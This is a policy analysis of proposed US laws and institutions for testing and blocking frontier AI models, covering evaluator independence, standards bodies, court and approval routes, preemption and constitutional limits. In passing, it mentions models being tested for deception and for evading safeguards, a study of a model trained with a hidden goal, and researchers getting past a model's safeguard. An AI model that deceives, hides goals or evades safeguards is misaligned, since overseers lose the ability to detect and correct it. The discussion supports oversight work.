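Anthropic also worries about "evaluator shopping", where a developer seeks out the least demanding evaluator. To counter this, agencies could rate evaluators on criteria such as the rigour of their public reasoning and randomly assign highly rated ones to developers, especially when the stakes are high. Other possible safeguards include a common industry fund to pay evaluators and a waiting period before an evaluator's staff may work for a developer. These are only suggestions, and the basic duty would let a developer choose and pay its own evaluator.

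Anthropic's rule on financial interests also has a gap. Read literally, it would let a developer own part of an evaluator, though not the reverse. Meta, which develops large models, bought 49% of the data company Scale in 2025. In October 2026 Scale released DualChem, a test meant to help government agencies judge the risk of AI models in chemistry, as FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reported. Anthropic does propose that evaluators disclose their ownership and funding, which would at least make such a tie visible.

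### The record of rating agencies and auditors

The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* names credit ratings as the closest comparison for AI companies that fund their own evaluators. Before the 2008 financial crisis, a bank that packaged mortgages into bonds paid an agency to rate the bonds, and could switch to a rival if it disliked the rating. Congress's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission later found that 83% of the mortgage securities that Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 were eventually downgraded.

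The conflict of interest was only part of the problem, because the rating agencies also relied on models that underestimated how far house prices could fall nationwide. Anthropic's ban on financial interests would have done little about the conflict, since the agencies wanted the banks' next fee whether or not they owned bank shares. Random assignment would have dealt with it more directly. In 2010 the US Senate voted for a board that would assign agencies to rate certain securities. The final law instead asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to study the idea, and the SEC never adopted it.

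Auditing companies' accounts has a similar history. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work, and the next year Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal. Congress then barred auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit and created a public board to inspect audits, but companies still choose and pay their auditors. The board's inspections have shown investors how often audits fall short, but they had not made audits reliable by 2023, when the board found serious deficiencies in 46% of those it inspected. The rate for all audits is probably lower because the board often picks riskier ones.

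An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat gives the best evidence for Anthropic's suggestions. Factories there normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Esther Duflo and three other economists worked with the state regulator to change this for a random half of 473 factories. The regulator randomly assigned an auditor to each of these factories, paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund, and sent other people to repeat some of the measurements. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories polluted less.

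The experiment is encouraging for pooled funding and random assignment, although it changed several things at once, so it cannot separate their effects. The repeat measurements would be the hardest part to copy, because two honest AI evaluators may get very different results from the same model. A disagreement between them would not necessarily show that one had lied, whereas a second team can catch a dishonest auditor by measuring the smoke from the same chimney.

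### Hassabis's standards body

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published on 14 July 2026, Hassabis proposed a single testing body in place of competing evaluators. Industry would provide most of its funding, so that it could hire excellent people and pay for the computing needed for large-scale tests. It would work with federal agencies and the US national laboratories on national security. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), he wanted a board with an independent majority, including winners of the Turing Award (computing's highest prize), alongside members from industry, government and the open-source community. In the essay itself, he says only that the board would include independent experts and open-source representatives.

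The body would use benchmarks to decide which models count as frontier. It would test those models for dangerous skills in cybersecurity and biology, and for signs of deception or attempts to get around safeguards. It would update the tests perhaps every quarter. The labs would help design the tests at first, but later the body would write its own and keep them secret so that developers could not train models to pass them. It might also coordinate a slowdown among the labs if the danger became serious enough.

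At first, the labs would voluntarily share their models for review "up to 30 days before release". Once the tests had proved effective and robust, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the US market, which amounts to prior approval.

Hassabis did not specify who would decide when the tests were ready, and a lab worried about failing could keep arguing that they were not. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI who now runs a safety research group, accepted the practical case for starting with a voluntary system but wanted a precise timetable for making it mandatory, Kahn reported. The 30 days are also a maximum, so a lab could comply by handing over its model the day before release, which would leave the testers time for very little.

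The proposal quickly attracted support from Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and its head of AI, Mustafa Suleyman, as well as Jack Dorsey of the payments company Block and Aaron Levie of the software company Box. Altman called it "thoughtful", and Elon Musk considered it a good starting point. *Hassabis' AI Standards Idea Gets Support* also lists the investors Ashton Kutcher and Chamath Palihapitiya as supporters. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser who has generally opposed anything resembling a licence, preferred it to direct government regulation.

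Many of these people run or invest in AI companies, so their approval is weak evidence of how strict the body would be. They also had a recent reason to want predictable rules, because in June the government had used export controls to force Anthropic to switch off its best models. Amodei was the main exception among the heads of the leading labs. Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026) contrasted Hassabis's plan with Amodei's preference for a federal agency that could block a model from its first day.

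### How FINRA works

Hassabis modeled his proposal on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit that regulates American brokers. Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) describes FINRA's main jobs as writing and enforcing rules, watching the markets for manipulation and insider trading, licensing securities professionals, and resolving disputes. FINRA's members fund this work through fees.

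A firm that sells securities to the public generally has to belong to FINRA, so it cannot leave when it dislikes a decision. FINRA can fine, suspend or expel a firm. The SEC approves FINRA's rules and can overturn its penalties, and in 2024 a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling one firm until the SEC had reviewed the decision. An AI body with the power to refuse a model would probably need a government agency to oversee it in the same way.

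FINRA's board has more public members than industry members, but critics still consider FINRA too lenient. Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused it of favouring the firms that fund it. Brad Bennett, who once ran its enforcement department, said some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay an occasional multimillion-dollar fine than to follow the rules. Kahn also cites an analysis of FINRA's power to label high-risk brokerages "restricted". In the first year it had this power, FINRA never used it, while the consulting firm SLCG found at least 13 brokerages that seemed to deserve the label. SLCG advises law firms that bring securities cases, so it may have had an interest in finding many.

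These complaints are about whether FINRA punishes firms hard enough, not whether it examines them competently. An AI body might test models well but fail to reject those that fall short. It would also depend more on its largest members than FINRA does. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, so few of them could hurt it much by withholding their fees. If six AI labs shared the cost of a testing body equally, each would supply about 17% of its budget, and any of them could leave as long as membership remained voluntary.

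Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us*, concludes from the history of financial regulation that self-regulatory bodies can play a narrow role but cannot replace public oversight. The Council on Foreign Relations suggests that AI companies could help pay for shared testing equipment, such as computers, while money from outside the industry would fund the work of defining "safe" and "tested." The companies would then have no financial influence over the standard a model must meet.

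### The plan for a body under the SEC

Three days after Hassabis published his essay, Bloomberg reported that the Trump administration was considering something similar. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an independent AI regulator that would report to the SEC, according to Claims Journal's version of the story, *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). The plan would give both Wall Street and Silicon Valley a larger part in setting safety standards. It was with the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and the president had not yet reviewed it. It was unclear who would pay for the body, what tests it would use or what exactly the SEC would do.

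The administration does not appear to have adopted the plan by early December. In September, Bessent told a House committee that the best guarantee of safety was to hold AI companies liable for what they build. FedScoop's *Treasury's Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs* reported that he also warned against letting the large labs have "regulatory capture". The same warning could easily apply to an industry-funded regulator, although he was not discussing the SEC plan.

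Two weeks later, six technology companies signed a one-page voluntary accord at the White House. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) lists its provisions, including internal controls, an internal team to check them and an independent external auditor. On 3 December the White House announced that the companies would hire their auditors by the end of the month. They would also aim to have independent board committees meet by 31 January 2027, according to Channel NewsAsia's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

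The administration ended the year with a weaker arrangement than the one it had considered in July. Each company hires its own auditor, as banks hired rating agencies before 2008, and the accord creates no common body to test the models. The SEC plan could still return. In October the president set up an AI task force and gave it 120 days to make recommendations, so they are due around 1 February. Its head, Jay Clayton, chaired the SEC from 2017 to 2020 and knows FINRA well.

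### Security agencies

Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) notes that Clayton was also the director of national intelligence when he took charge of the task force. The administration had already considered giving intelligence officials a direct role in testing. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) describes an option from May under which the National Security Agency (NSA), the national cyber director and the director of national intelligence would oversee reviews of new models. The reviews would not necessarily have stopped a release.

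Some tests need people with access to classified information. An AI company's employees usually cannot tell whether a model's answer about nuclear weapons is correct, because the correct answer is classified. Specialists at the National Nuclear Security Administration can check, and they have tested Anthropic's models for this reason since 2024. National Security Agency staff would likewise have a good idea of which hacking skills would be new to a foreign government.

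But security agencies have their own conflict of interest. The NSA breaks into foreign computer systems as well as protecting American ones, so it might see a model that finds unknown software flaws as a useful tool and prefer to keep the flaws secret, while the developer and the public would want them fixed. Its findings would often be classified, so outsiders could not check whether a favourable review was deserved.

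Hatheway objects that intelligence officials would examine only national security risks and ignore matters such as privacy and the reliability of information. That is a fair complaint about AI oversight in general, but it matters less for a law that covers only the listed risks. Security agencies could sensibly run the classified tests and report the results to a civilian regulator, which would make the decision. Clayton has described a wider role for the government. In MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026), he says Americans want to know that the government is policing the labs, and the task force is considering mandatory incident reports.

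### What evaluators get to see

Any tester needs access to the model, and in 2026 the developers mostly decided how much to give. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that companies grant access one release at a time and under non-disclosure agreements. CAISI also works through voluntary agreements. It already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, and in May it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

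METR gets early access to models from OpenAI and Anthropic, along with free computing credits from labs it works with. The credits are worth money, although they don't give METR a share in either company, and a lab could stop providing them. According to Hatheway, organisations without such a relationship often cannot get full access to models and training data. An evaluator that publishes something embarrassing to a lab therefore has to consider whether the lab will give it access again. METR has published critical findings anyway, but a legal right of access would let evaluators do so without risking their access.

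The type of access matters too. In 2025 Anthropic researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to work out what was wrong with it. The three teams that had the model's weights and training data found the goal. The fourth, which could only send the model questions as a customer would, did not. Four teams are too few to prove much, but the result suggests that a regulator with only a customer's access could miss the kind of fault it most needs to find.

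The need for secure computing makes outside testing harder to arrange. If the model stays on the developer's servers, the developer may be able to see the testers' questions, and secret tests may not stay secret for long. If the developer hands over the weights, the testing body has to protect them. The Council on Foreign Relations points out that a body holding unreleased models from every leading lab would be one of the most valuable espionage targets in the world. A reasonable compromise would be a sealed facility at the developer's site, where the regulator controls the test records and the weights never leave the building. This would cost far more than remote access, and CAISI could not easily pay for it out of $10 million a year.

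### The shortage of qualified testers

Critics of outside testing argue that there aren't enough people to do it. Hatheway writes that nearly 80% of the world's AI computing power is in private hands and that nearly 70% of new American AI PhDs go straight into industry. Most researchers who could evaluate frontier models work for the companies that build them. These critics expect outside evaluators either to repeat the developer's own tests less competently or to depend on the developer to explain the results.

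The shortage of testers is worse for some risks than for others. A virologist doesn't need to know how to train a model to judge whether its laboratory advice would work, and most virologists don't work for AI companies. Many good hackers also work outside these companies. The researchers who got past Claude Fable 5's safeguard worked for Amazon, which invests in Anthropic but did not build the model. Testers for loss of control are the hardest to find. They need to understand how the newest models are trained and how those models might hide what they are doing, and few people outside the labs have seen a frontier training run firsthand.

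Hatheway would address the shortage with a network of research institutes at universities and nonprofits, with their own computers and long-term funding from governments and philanthropists. The institutes would take years to build, but talented researchers might accept lower salaries in return for good equipment and the freedom to publish. Hassabis would move faster by using the labs' money to offer competitive pay. A law could combine the two approaches by requiring every covered developer to pay a fee and letting a public body decide how to spend it.

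Former employees of the labs could fill many of the remaining jobs, since they already know how the models work. But they also have friends among the people they would be checking, and sometimes shares in the company. The government could exclude them altogether, as the administration's treatment of Burns suggests, but it would lose much of the available talent. It would be better to make them sell their shares and keep them away from their former employer's models for a year or two. Even then, because the field has so few leading companies, an expert who has worked at two of them might be unable to examine many of the models that most need testing.

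## What the government could do with the results

A safety test matters most when the developer and the government disagree about what the results mean. A developer that agrees with officials that its model is too dangerous will probably hold it back without an order. If the developer wants to release the model and officials object, the law has to specify who decides and which side must go to court if neither gives way.

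The table lists the main proposals roughly in order of legal force, starting with the weakest.

| Proposal | What allows a stop | Who decides | Who has to act first | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's policy paper | Nothing | The developer | Nobody | Not a bill |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | The developer skipped federal testing | Department of Energy | The developer, by submitting its model | Introduced in 2025, not enacted |
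| Anthropic's June framework | Any of four violations | An agency or a court | The agency | Not a bill |
| Anthropic's October draft | An imminent risk of major harm | A federal judge in Washington | Commerce Department, by going to court | Private draft, under revision |
| AI Kill Switch Act | A serious incident | Department of Homeland Security | The department | In a House committee |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | An imminent catastrophe | Secretary of Commerce | The Secretary | In a House committee; Trahan is revising it |
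| Senate draft | A model judged unsafe | The federal government | The government, after which the company may sue | Private draft |
| SAFE AI Act | Unacceptable danger | Secretary of Commerce | The Secretary | House discussion draft |
| MONITOR Act | The developer has no approval | A new regulator in the Commerce Department | The developer, by applying | Introduced in the Senate on 3 December |

### Compulsory tests with no power to block

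OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2 June 2026) would require the most capable models to undergo a CAISI evaluation before public release, once CAISI had enough staff and expertise. CAISI would test the model and its safeguards and recommend changes, but it could not approve or block a release. The developer would decide whether to release the model, and would have to publish CAISI's findings and its own response.

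If CAISI found that a model's filters let through instructions for growing a virus, the company could publish a statement disagreeing and release the model the same day. It would still have some reason to be careful, because under the plan developers would remain liable for severe harms, and federal agencies could not use frontier systems that had never had a recognised safety evaluation. As written, though, the second rule requires only that an evaluation took place, so a model that did badly could still qualify for federal use.

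OpenAI also wants Congress to set a deadline for each evaluation. If CAISI missed the deadline, even because it lacked staff or computers, the developer could release the model without penalty. Suppose the law allows 60 days, and CAISI has two teams that each need 30 days per model. If six models arrived together, the teams would finish four in time, and developers could release the other two unexamined. A company could also try to avoid evaluation by submitting its model when CAISI was busiest.

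In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a close reading of the paper for the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) considers this the paper's weakest point. Liability after a catastrophe does not undo it, and the requirement constrains companies least when the agency is most overloaded. She suggests a limited extension instead of automatic permission. She also sees a legitimate reason for OpenAI's design, which is to avoid putting a single government censor between a company and its release.

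OpenAI would be one of the companies covered, and its paper asks for much less than the licensing agency Altman proposed in 2023. In September 2026 the company moved partway back toward that proposal by supporting the FRONTIER Act's mandatory outside audits. A spokesperson told CBS News, however, that OpenAI had not endorsed the whole bill (*OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*).

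The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, the Hawley–Blumenthal bill of 2025, would require developers to submit their models for federal testing before release, according to Biometric Update. This resembles prior approval, but the bill belongs with compulsory testing because it sets no result that a model must achieve to pass. Its fines of at least $1 million a day make it much harder to ignore than OpenAI's version of compulsory testing.

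### Blocking a model through a court

Anthropic's June framework would let an agency act against a developer for any of four violations:

- The developer has not completed and published a required system card, risk report or independent evaluation.
- The evaluator was not sufficiently qualified or disinterested.
- The evaluator did not have enough time or access to do the job properly.
- The developer's risk assessment or the independent evaluation found that its models, as deployed, pose a significant risk of catastrophe even with safeguards.

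Only the last of these concerns the danger itself. The others let the agency act without having to prove a claim about biology or computer security. It is much easier to prove that an evaluator had three days with a model than that the model could cause a pandemic.

The possible remedies are fines, a ban on deploying further covered models until the developer corrects the violation, and, in extreme cases, restrictions on models already in use. Read literally, the ban would not cover a dangerous model the developer had already released. The government could restrict that model only in extreme cases.

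Anthropic then offers several ways to restrain the agency. The agency might have to sue for every remedy. In an emergency, it could impose a temporary remedy, which would lapse after a set period unless a court upheld it. Another option, "cabined discretion", would let the agency act only on the four violations, not on its own assessment of risk. Anthropic also suggests requiring the agency to hold equally capable models to the same standards and giving developers fast judicial review.

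Cabined discretion would make it harder for an official to punish a company for its politics or favour its rival. It would also leave a serious gap, because the agency would have no violation to cite if the developer and its evaluator both called a model safe but government scientists with classified information found that it could help build a weapon. Anthropic presents these safeguards as options that lawmakers can combine, so Congress could leave this one out.

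Anthropic took a draft bill to lawmakers in October. According to Baker Botts, it would give outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department 72 hours to report an imminent risk of a kind listed in the bill. The department could then ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model, but only over a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than 50 people being killed or seriously injured, or of more than $1 billion in damage.

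The draft requires more than the framework does before the government can block a model. The government could not block a model because its developer gave the evaluator too little time, though the developer might face another penalty. A cyberattack could plausibly reach the $1 billion figure, since the 2017 NotPetya attack caused an estimated $10 billion in damage. It would be difficult to show in advance that a particular model is likely to contribute to such an attack.

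The draft would also bar every other federal agency from suspending a model. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this clause, because the government used export controls in June to make it switch off Claude Fable 5. The clause also has a public justification, since a developer should know which official can stop its business and what that official has to prove. But the whole government would then depend on one department to notice the danger and decide to sue.

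### Blocking a model by order

An agency with the power to issue orders can act without first persuading a judge. The developer must obey or sue, and the model usually stays off the market while the case continues. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, the 1946 law that governs most federal agencies, a court normally asks whether the agency considered the evidence and gave sensible reasons, so a judge can uphold an order without agreeing with the agency's conclusion. Congress can write a stricter test. The FRONTIER Act, for example, requires the Secretary of Commerce to justify an emergency order when a developer challenges it.

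The July text of that bill lets the Secretary step in only at a very late stage. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed and promotes the kind of private verification the bill would create, praised most of it but wanted the government to be able to press companies to close gaps in their safeguards earlier, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent". Trahan's November revision keeps a power to block, but according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the revision sets no binding federal safety standards and is the least prescriptive of the three main bills before Congress.

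The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft by Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would set such standards. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them internally or released them. Models would have to meet the standards, and the Secretary of Commerce could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would also be liable when their models took unintended actions that harmed other people.

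This comes close to prior approval, but the developer does not have to wait for the government to sign off. Under American car regulation, carmakers similarly declare that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards and sell them without a permit, and the government can later order a recall. The SAFE AI Act would also put a government tester inside the company, which car regulation does not do.

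The draft would also let CAISI limit how fast the capabilities of companies' models grow and require companies to maintain a set level of human oversight. Shakeel Hashim, who wrote the comparison of the bills, thinks this could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research. He calls SAFE the strongest of the three but says timing is its biggest problem. The emergency power would take effect almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months. If the president signed the bill in March 2027, those measures would start in September 2028.

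The Senate draft includes a duty to guard against catastrophe and would also let the government block certain models it judged unsafe. A company could challenge the decision in federal court. Stan relays a Reuters report that the negotiators, Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar, were still discussing how much power the government should have. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to test their models, but who would run the tests was still in dispute.

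The AI Kill Switch Act deals with emergencies after a system is in use. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), developers would have to report covered incidents within 15 days and keep the ability to shut down their systems. The Department of Homeland Security could then order a slowdown or shutdown after consulting the Commerce Department and intelligence officials. Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. The bill would not have covered that attack because it excludes incidents during structured testing and systems that a company has not offered to others.

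Whether an order works depends on the penalty for disobeying it. The Kill Switch Act would fine companies up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, a year of disobedience would cost up to $7.3 billion, or about 15% of revenue. The June draft behind the FRONTIER Act had penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). One violation lasting a year would cost the same company up to $365 million, or about 0.7% of revenue, which it might accept in order to launch early. Anthropic's proposal to scale fines with global revenue would avoid this problem if the percentage were high enough.

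### Permission before release

The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on 3 December according to Targeted News Service, would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Private verification organisations would examine the models, and a new regulator in the Commerce Department would run the system. Schiff had praised the idea of independent monitors inside AI companies in September, in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), and argued that only legislation could make every company accept them.

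MONITOR would put the burden of proof on the developer, as aviation law does, so a poor or incomplete test would be a reason to delay release. If developers submitted six models at once to an agency that could examine only four within 60 days, the last two would stay off the market for another month.

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, has called for FDA-style approval of AI models. A drug company must give the FDA evidence that a drug is safe and substantial evidence that it works. The FDA has 180 days to approve the application or offer the company a hearing, unless the two sides agree to extend the deadline. A company whose application is refused can appeal to a federal court. An AI regulator could copy the burden of proof and the right of appeal fairly easily. Requiring proof of effectiveness would be harder, because a general-purpose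 model has no single purpose to test.

Representative Pramila Jayapal's framework relies on charters, which American law uses for national banks. A bank's charter is a licence for the company, so a similar AI charter would need an additional rule about each new model to do what MONITOR does.

A deadline could weaken any of these schemes if a model counted as approved whenever the regulator failed to answer in time, as the 60-day limit weakened the drug law of 1938. The sponsors of an approval bill therefore have to decide what happens when the regulator misses the deadline, and that choice may matter more than whether they call the approval a licence.

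### One ambiguous result under two laws

In a hypothetical case, a developer wants to offer a model through its own servers. An evaluator recruits 120 beginners and asks them to carry out laboratory steps similar to those for making a virus. Sixty can use the model and the internet, and the rest can use only the internet. Nine people in the first group (15%) succeed, compared with four in the second (6.7%).

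The model may have more than doubled the beginners' success rate, but a gap this large would appear by chance about one time in seven even if the model made no difference. The 95% confidence interval for the change in success rate runs from a reduction of 3 percentage points to an increase of 19. The evaluator writes that the model may give meaningful help but that the trial's results are inconclusive.

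Under Anthropic's October draft, the evaluator must first decide whether the result shows an imminent risk, which it would have to report within 72 hours. It could reasonably decide that the result does not. If it does report the result, the Commerce Department has to persuade a judge that someone might soon use the model to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. The developer's lawyers will point out that the trial was inconclusive, the work was harmless and a real attacker would also have to get past the filters. The release goes ahead unless the judge finds the government's forecast convincing.

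The June framework would probably produce the same outcome for a different reason. An evaluator that cannot rule out a significant risk has not found one, and under cabined discretion the agency may not add its own judgement. The agency could still argue that the evaluator lacked enough time for a proper study, which is a separate violation. This may be its best option, because it could ask the developer for a bigger trial without having to prove that the model is dangerous.

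Under MONITOR, the regulator can keep the model off the market by telling the developer that the evidence is insufficient, without having to prove anything itself. A trial with an 80% chance of detecting a difference this large would need about 430 participants, nearly three times as many as the real 2026 trial. If the law allowed conditional approval, the regulator could also let hospitals and vetted laboratories use the model while the trial continued, and require the public version to refuse advanced biology questions.

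Suppose officials, after reviewing the evidence, estimate a 30% chance that the model gives beginners real help. A judge who requires the government to show that danger is more likely than not would allow the release, while a regulator who requires 95% confidence in safety would refuse it. These two standards lead to opposite decisions whenever the estimated chance of danger is between 5% and 50%. If the estimates are accurate, for every ten models like this one, the approval law would block seven harmless models and the court route would allow the release of three dangerous ones.

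The wording of the court route could narrow this difference. The October draft refers to a "foreseeable" risk, and a judge might decide that a 30% chance of giving real help to someone making a pandemic virus meets that standard. Lawmakers who prefer courts should therefore specify how likely the harm must be, and allow a lower probability when the possible harm is greater. Otherwise the first judge to hear a case will have to set the threshold, probably in a few days and with the model about to go on sale.

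### The effect on state law

Congress can displace, or *preempt*, state law in two ways. A federal *floor* overrides weaker state rules but leaves stricter ones in place, while a *ceiling* overrides the stricter ones too. If federal law gave companies 15 days to report an incident and a state gave them three, the three-day deadline would still apply under a floor but not under a ceiling.

Companies generally want a single national standard, and their argument is strongest for testing. OpenAI's *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* argues that frontier testing requires expertise, resources and access that no state can fully replicate. Representative Scott Peters, a Democratic cosponsor of the FRONTIER Act, made a similar case for uniform standards in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office. Developers usually offer the same model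 across the country, so the strictest state could in practice set the rule for everyone. If California adopted prior approval under a federal floor, people in Texas might have to wait for California to approve a model.

By preempting state laws, Congress could remove working rules before the federal replacement functions. Khan makes this objection to OpenAI's paper, since SB 53 is already in force and CAISI does not yet have methods for measuring some of the risks. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the June draft behind the FRONTIER Act the best federal framework proposed so far, but thought its sweeping preemption made it harmful overall. That draft would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies build AI models.

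The narrower July bill would have barred new substantive state obligations on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. In November, Trahan published a summary of a revised version that would keep stricter state laws, but Broadband Breakfast reported that no bill text had followed by 26 November. According to Hashim and colleagues, none of the three main bills in December would preempt stronger state laws. The Senate draft reported in September would override state AI laws.

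Anthropic's position is harder to reconcile. In its June framework, Anthropic opposed preemption unless Congress enacted a regime at least as strong as the strongest measures the framework recommended, and even then wanted courts to read any preemption narrowly. The October draft would override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, while letting the government block a model only in the extreme cases described above. By the June framework's standard, the October draft does not seem strong enough to justify its preemption of state laws.

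### What Congress could pass

Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that, in September, Obernolte hoped for a November hearing on the FRONTIER Act and a combined AI bill ready for a floor vote in December. He and Trahan have since diverged. She says they are still talking, but he has not formally joined her revised version, so SAFE is the only one of the three main bills with a Republican sponsor.

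Bills that have not become law expire when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Sponsors can reintroduce the same text the next day, but committees must start over. Democrats will also take control of both chambers, so Thune and Cruz will lose the positions that gave them control over the Senate draft. Lieu, who joins the House Democratic leadership in January, is drafting his own testing and auditing bill with a federal floor.

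Lau and colleagues put the new Democratic majorities at 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House. Most bills need 60 votes to overcome a Senate filibuster, so an AI law would need at least four Republican votes. If President Trump vetoed it, an override would need two-thirds of both chambers, or about 11 Republican senators and 31 Republican representatives if every Democrat voted in favour. The AP reports that lawmakers have not agreed on the core ideas or on preemption. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) identifies openings for bipartisan bills but describes their scope and timing as uncertain under divided government.

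### Whether releasing a model is speech

A company denied permission to release a model might argue that the law violated the First Amendment. Its best-known precedent would be *Bernstein v. Department of Justice*. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program in the 1990s and wanted to publish its source code. The government treated encryption software as a weapon for export purposes and told him he needed a licence. In 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled for him, two to one. It held that cryptographers use source code to express ideas, and that the licensing system was a *prior restraint*, meaning a rule that requires official permission before someone may speak.

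*Bernstein* is weaker than its reputation suggests. The appeals court withdrew the opinion so that more judges could rehear the case, and the government loosened its export rules before they did. The panel had also stressed that it was not protecting all software. It relied on the fact that people can read source code. Nobody can learn an idea by reading billions of model weights in the same way, although a researcher who publishes weights may well want to share a scientific result.

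Other courts have accepted that code can be speech and still let the government regulate what the code does. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a federal appeals court upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted the program's function. A rule about whether a model can break into a network also seems to target function. A rule about whether it will explain how to grow a virus is harder to defend on that ground, since the harm comes from what the reader learns. Courts have not settled whether a chatbot's words are protected speech. In May 2025, at an early stage of a case against Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that the output of the company's chatbot was speech.

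If a court treated release as protected speech, the government would face a strong presumption against prior restraints. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers. Courts may treat dangerous technical information differently. In 1979 a federal judge temporarily barred the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped that case after similar information appeared elsewhere, so no higher court decided whether the judge was right.

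In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court set out what a government must do if it requires permission for speech. The censor must prove in court that the film is unprotected, can hold it back only for a brief, fixed period before then, and must allow for a prompt judicial decision. Anthropic's court route fits these conditions well, but an approval law that let an agency wait indefinitely for better evidence would not meet them. OpenAI's rule that a missed deadline means permission also resembles the time limits that courts have demanded from censors, though it looks weak as a safety measure.

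Supporters of prior approval can answer that most frontier models are commercial services running on a company's own computers, and that selling access to one is more like operating a machine than publishing a book. The Supreme Court has also relaxed the *Freedman* conditions for permit systems that do not judge the content of speech, such as permits for events in public parks. In January 2025 it upheld a law that would ban TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it, accepting the government's national security reasons even though the app carries the speech of millions.

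An approval law for hosted models would have a good chance of surviving a court challenge if it covered only a few severe risks, set a short deadline and allowed quick appeals. The free-speech argument against approval is considerably stronger for someone who wants to publish a model's weights, so the government's legal position would be weakest for these releases, which nobody can reverse.

### Fair hearings and delegated power

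The Fifth Amendment also requires the government to follow a fair procedure before it takes away someone's property, and a ban on selling a model could cost its developer billions of dollars. Courts weigh the size of that loss, the risk that officials have made a mistake and the urgency of the government's reason. In an emergency, officials may often act first and hold the hearing afterwards. In 1950 the Supreme Court let the government seize food supplements that it considered misleadingly labelled before the seller had a hearing. The emergency orders in the FRONTIER and SAFE bills would probably meet the fair-procedure requirement if a hearing followed soon.

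Secret evidence makes a fair hearing harder. In *Ralls v. Committee on Foreign Investment* (2014), a federal appeals court reviewed a presidential order forcing a Chinese-owned company to give up wind farms near a Navy training site. The court held that the company should have seen the unclassified evidence and had a chance to reply. An AI regulator could keep a classified weapons test secret, but it would probably have to give the developer the unclassified reasons for its decision. A developer told only that its model had failed could not fix the fault or challenge the finding.

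When Congress gives an agency power, it must also give some guidance on how to use it. The Supreme Court calls this guidance an "intelligible principle" and has struck down laws for lacking one only twice, both times in 1935. It rejected another such challenge in June 2025, in *FCC v. Consumers' Research*. A law that told the Commerce Department to prevent significant risks of biological attack would probably meet this standard, and numerical thresholds such as 50 people or $1 billion would make it more likely to survive a challenge.

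An agency that claimed the same power under an older law would have a harder time defending it in court. Under *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), an agency needs clear authority from Congress for decisions of great economic and political importance. Since *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), judges have also interpreted unclear laws without deferring to the agency. So if Congress wrote "significant risk" into a law without defining it, judges might set much of the safety standard.

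Keeping the tests current would also be a problem. Khan notes that the Administrative Procedure Act generally requires an agency to publish a proposal, take comments and explain its choice before changing binding requirements. That often takes a year or more, whereas Hassabis wanted to update the tests perhaps every quarter. Congress could put the general standard in a formal rule and let testers change their methods under it, although a developer might complain that it could no longer tell in advance what it had to pass.

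The FRONTIER and MONITOR bills would both give private organisations much of the verification work. Courts generally allow a private body to assist an agency that supervises it and makes the final decision. They are much less willing to let one private company bind another, especially a competitor. An agency could therefore treat a verifier's unfavourable report as strong evidence for blocking a model, but a law that made the report final without review by a public official would likely be challenged in court.

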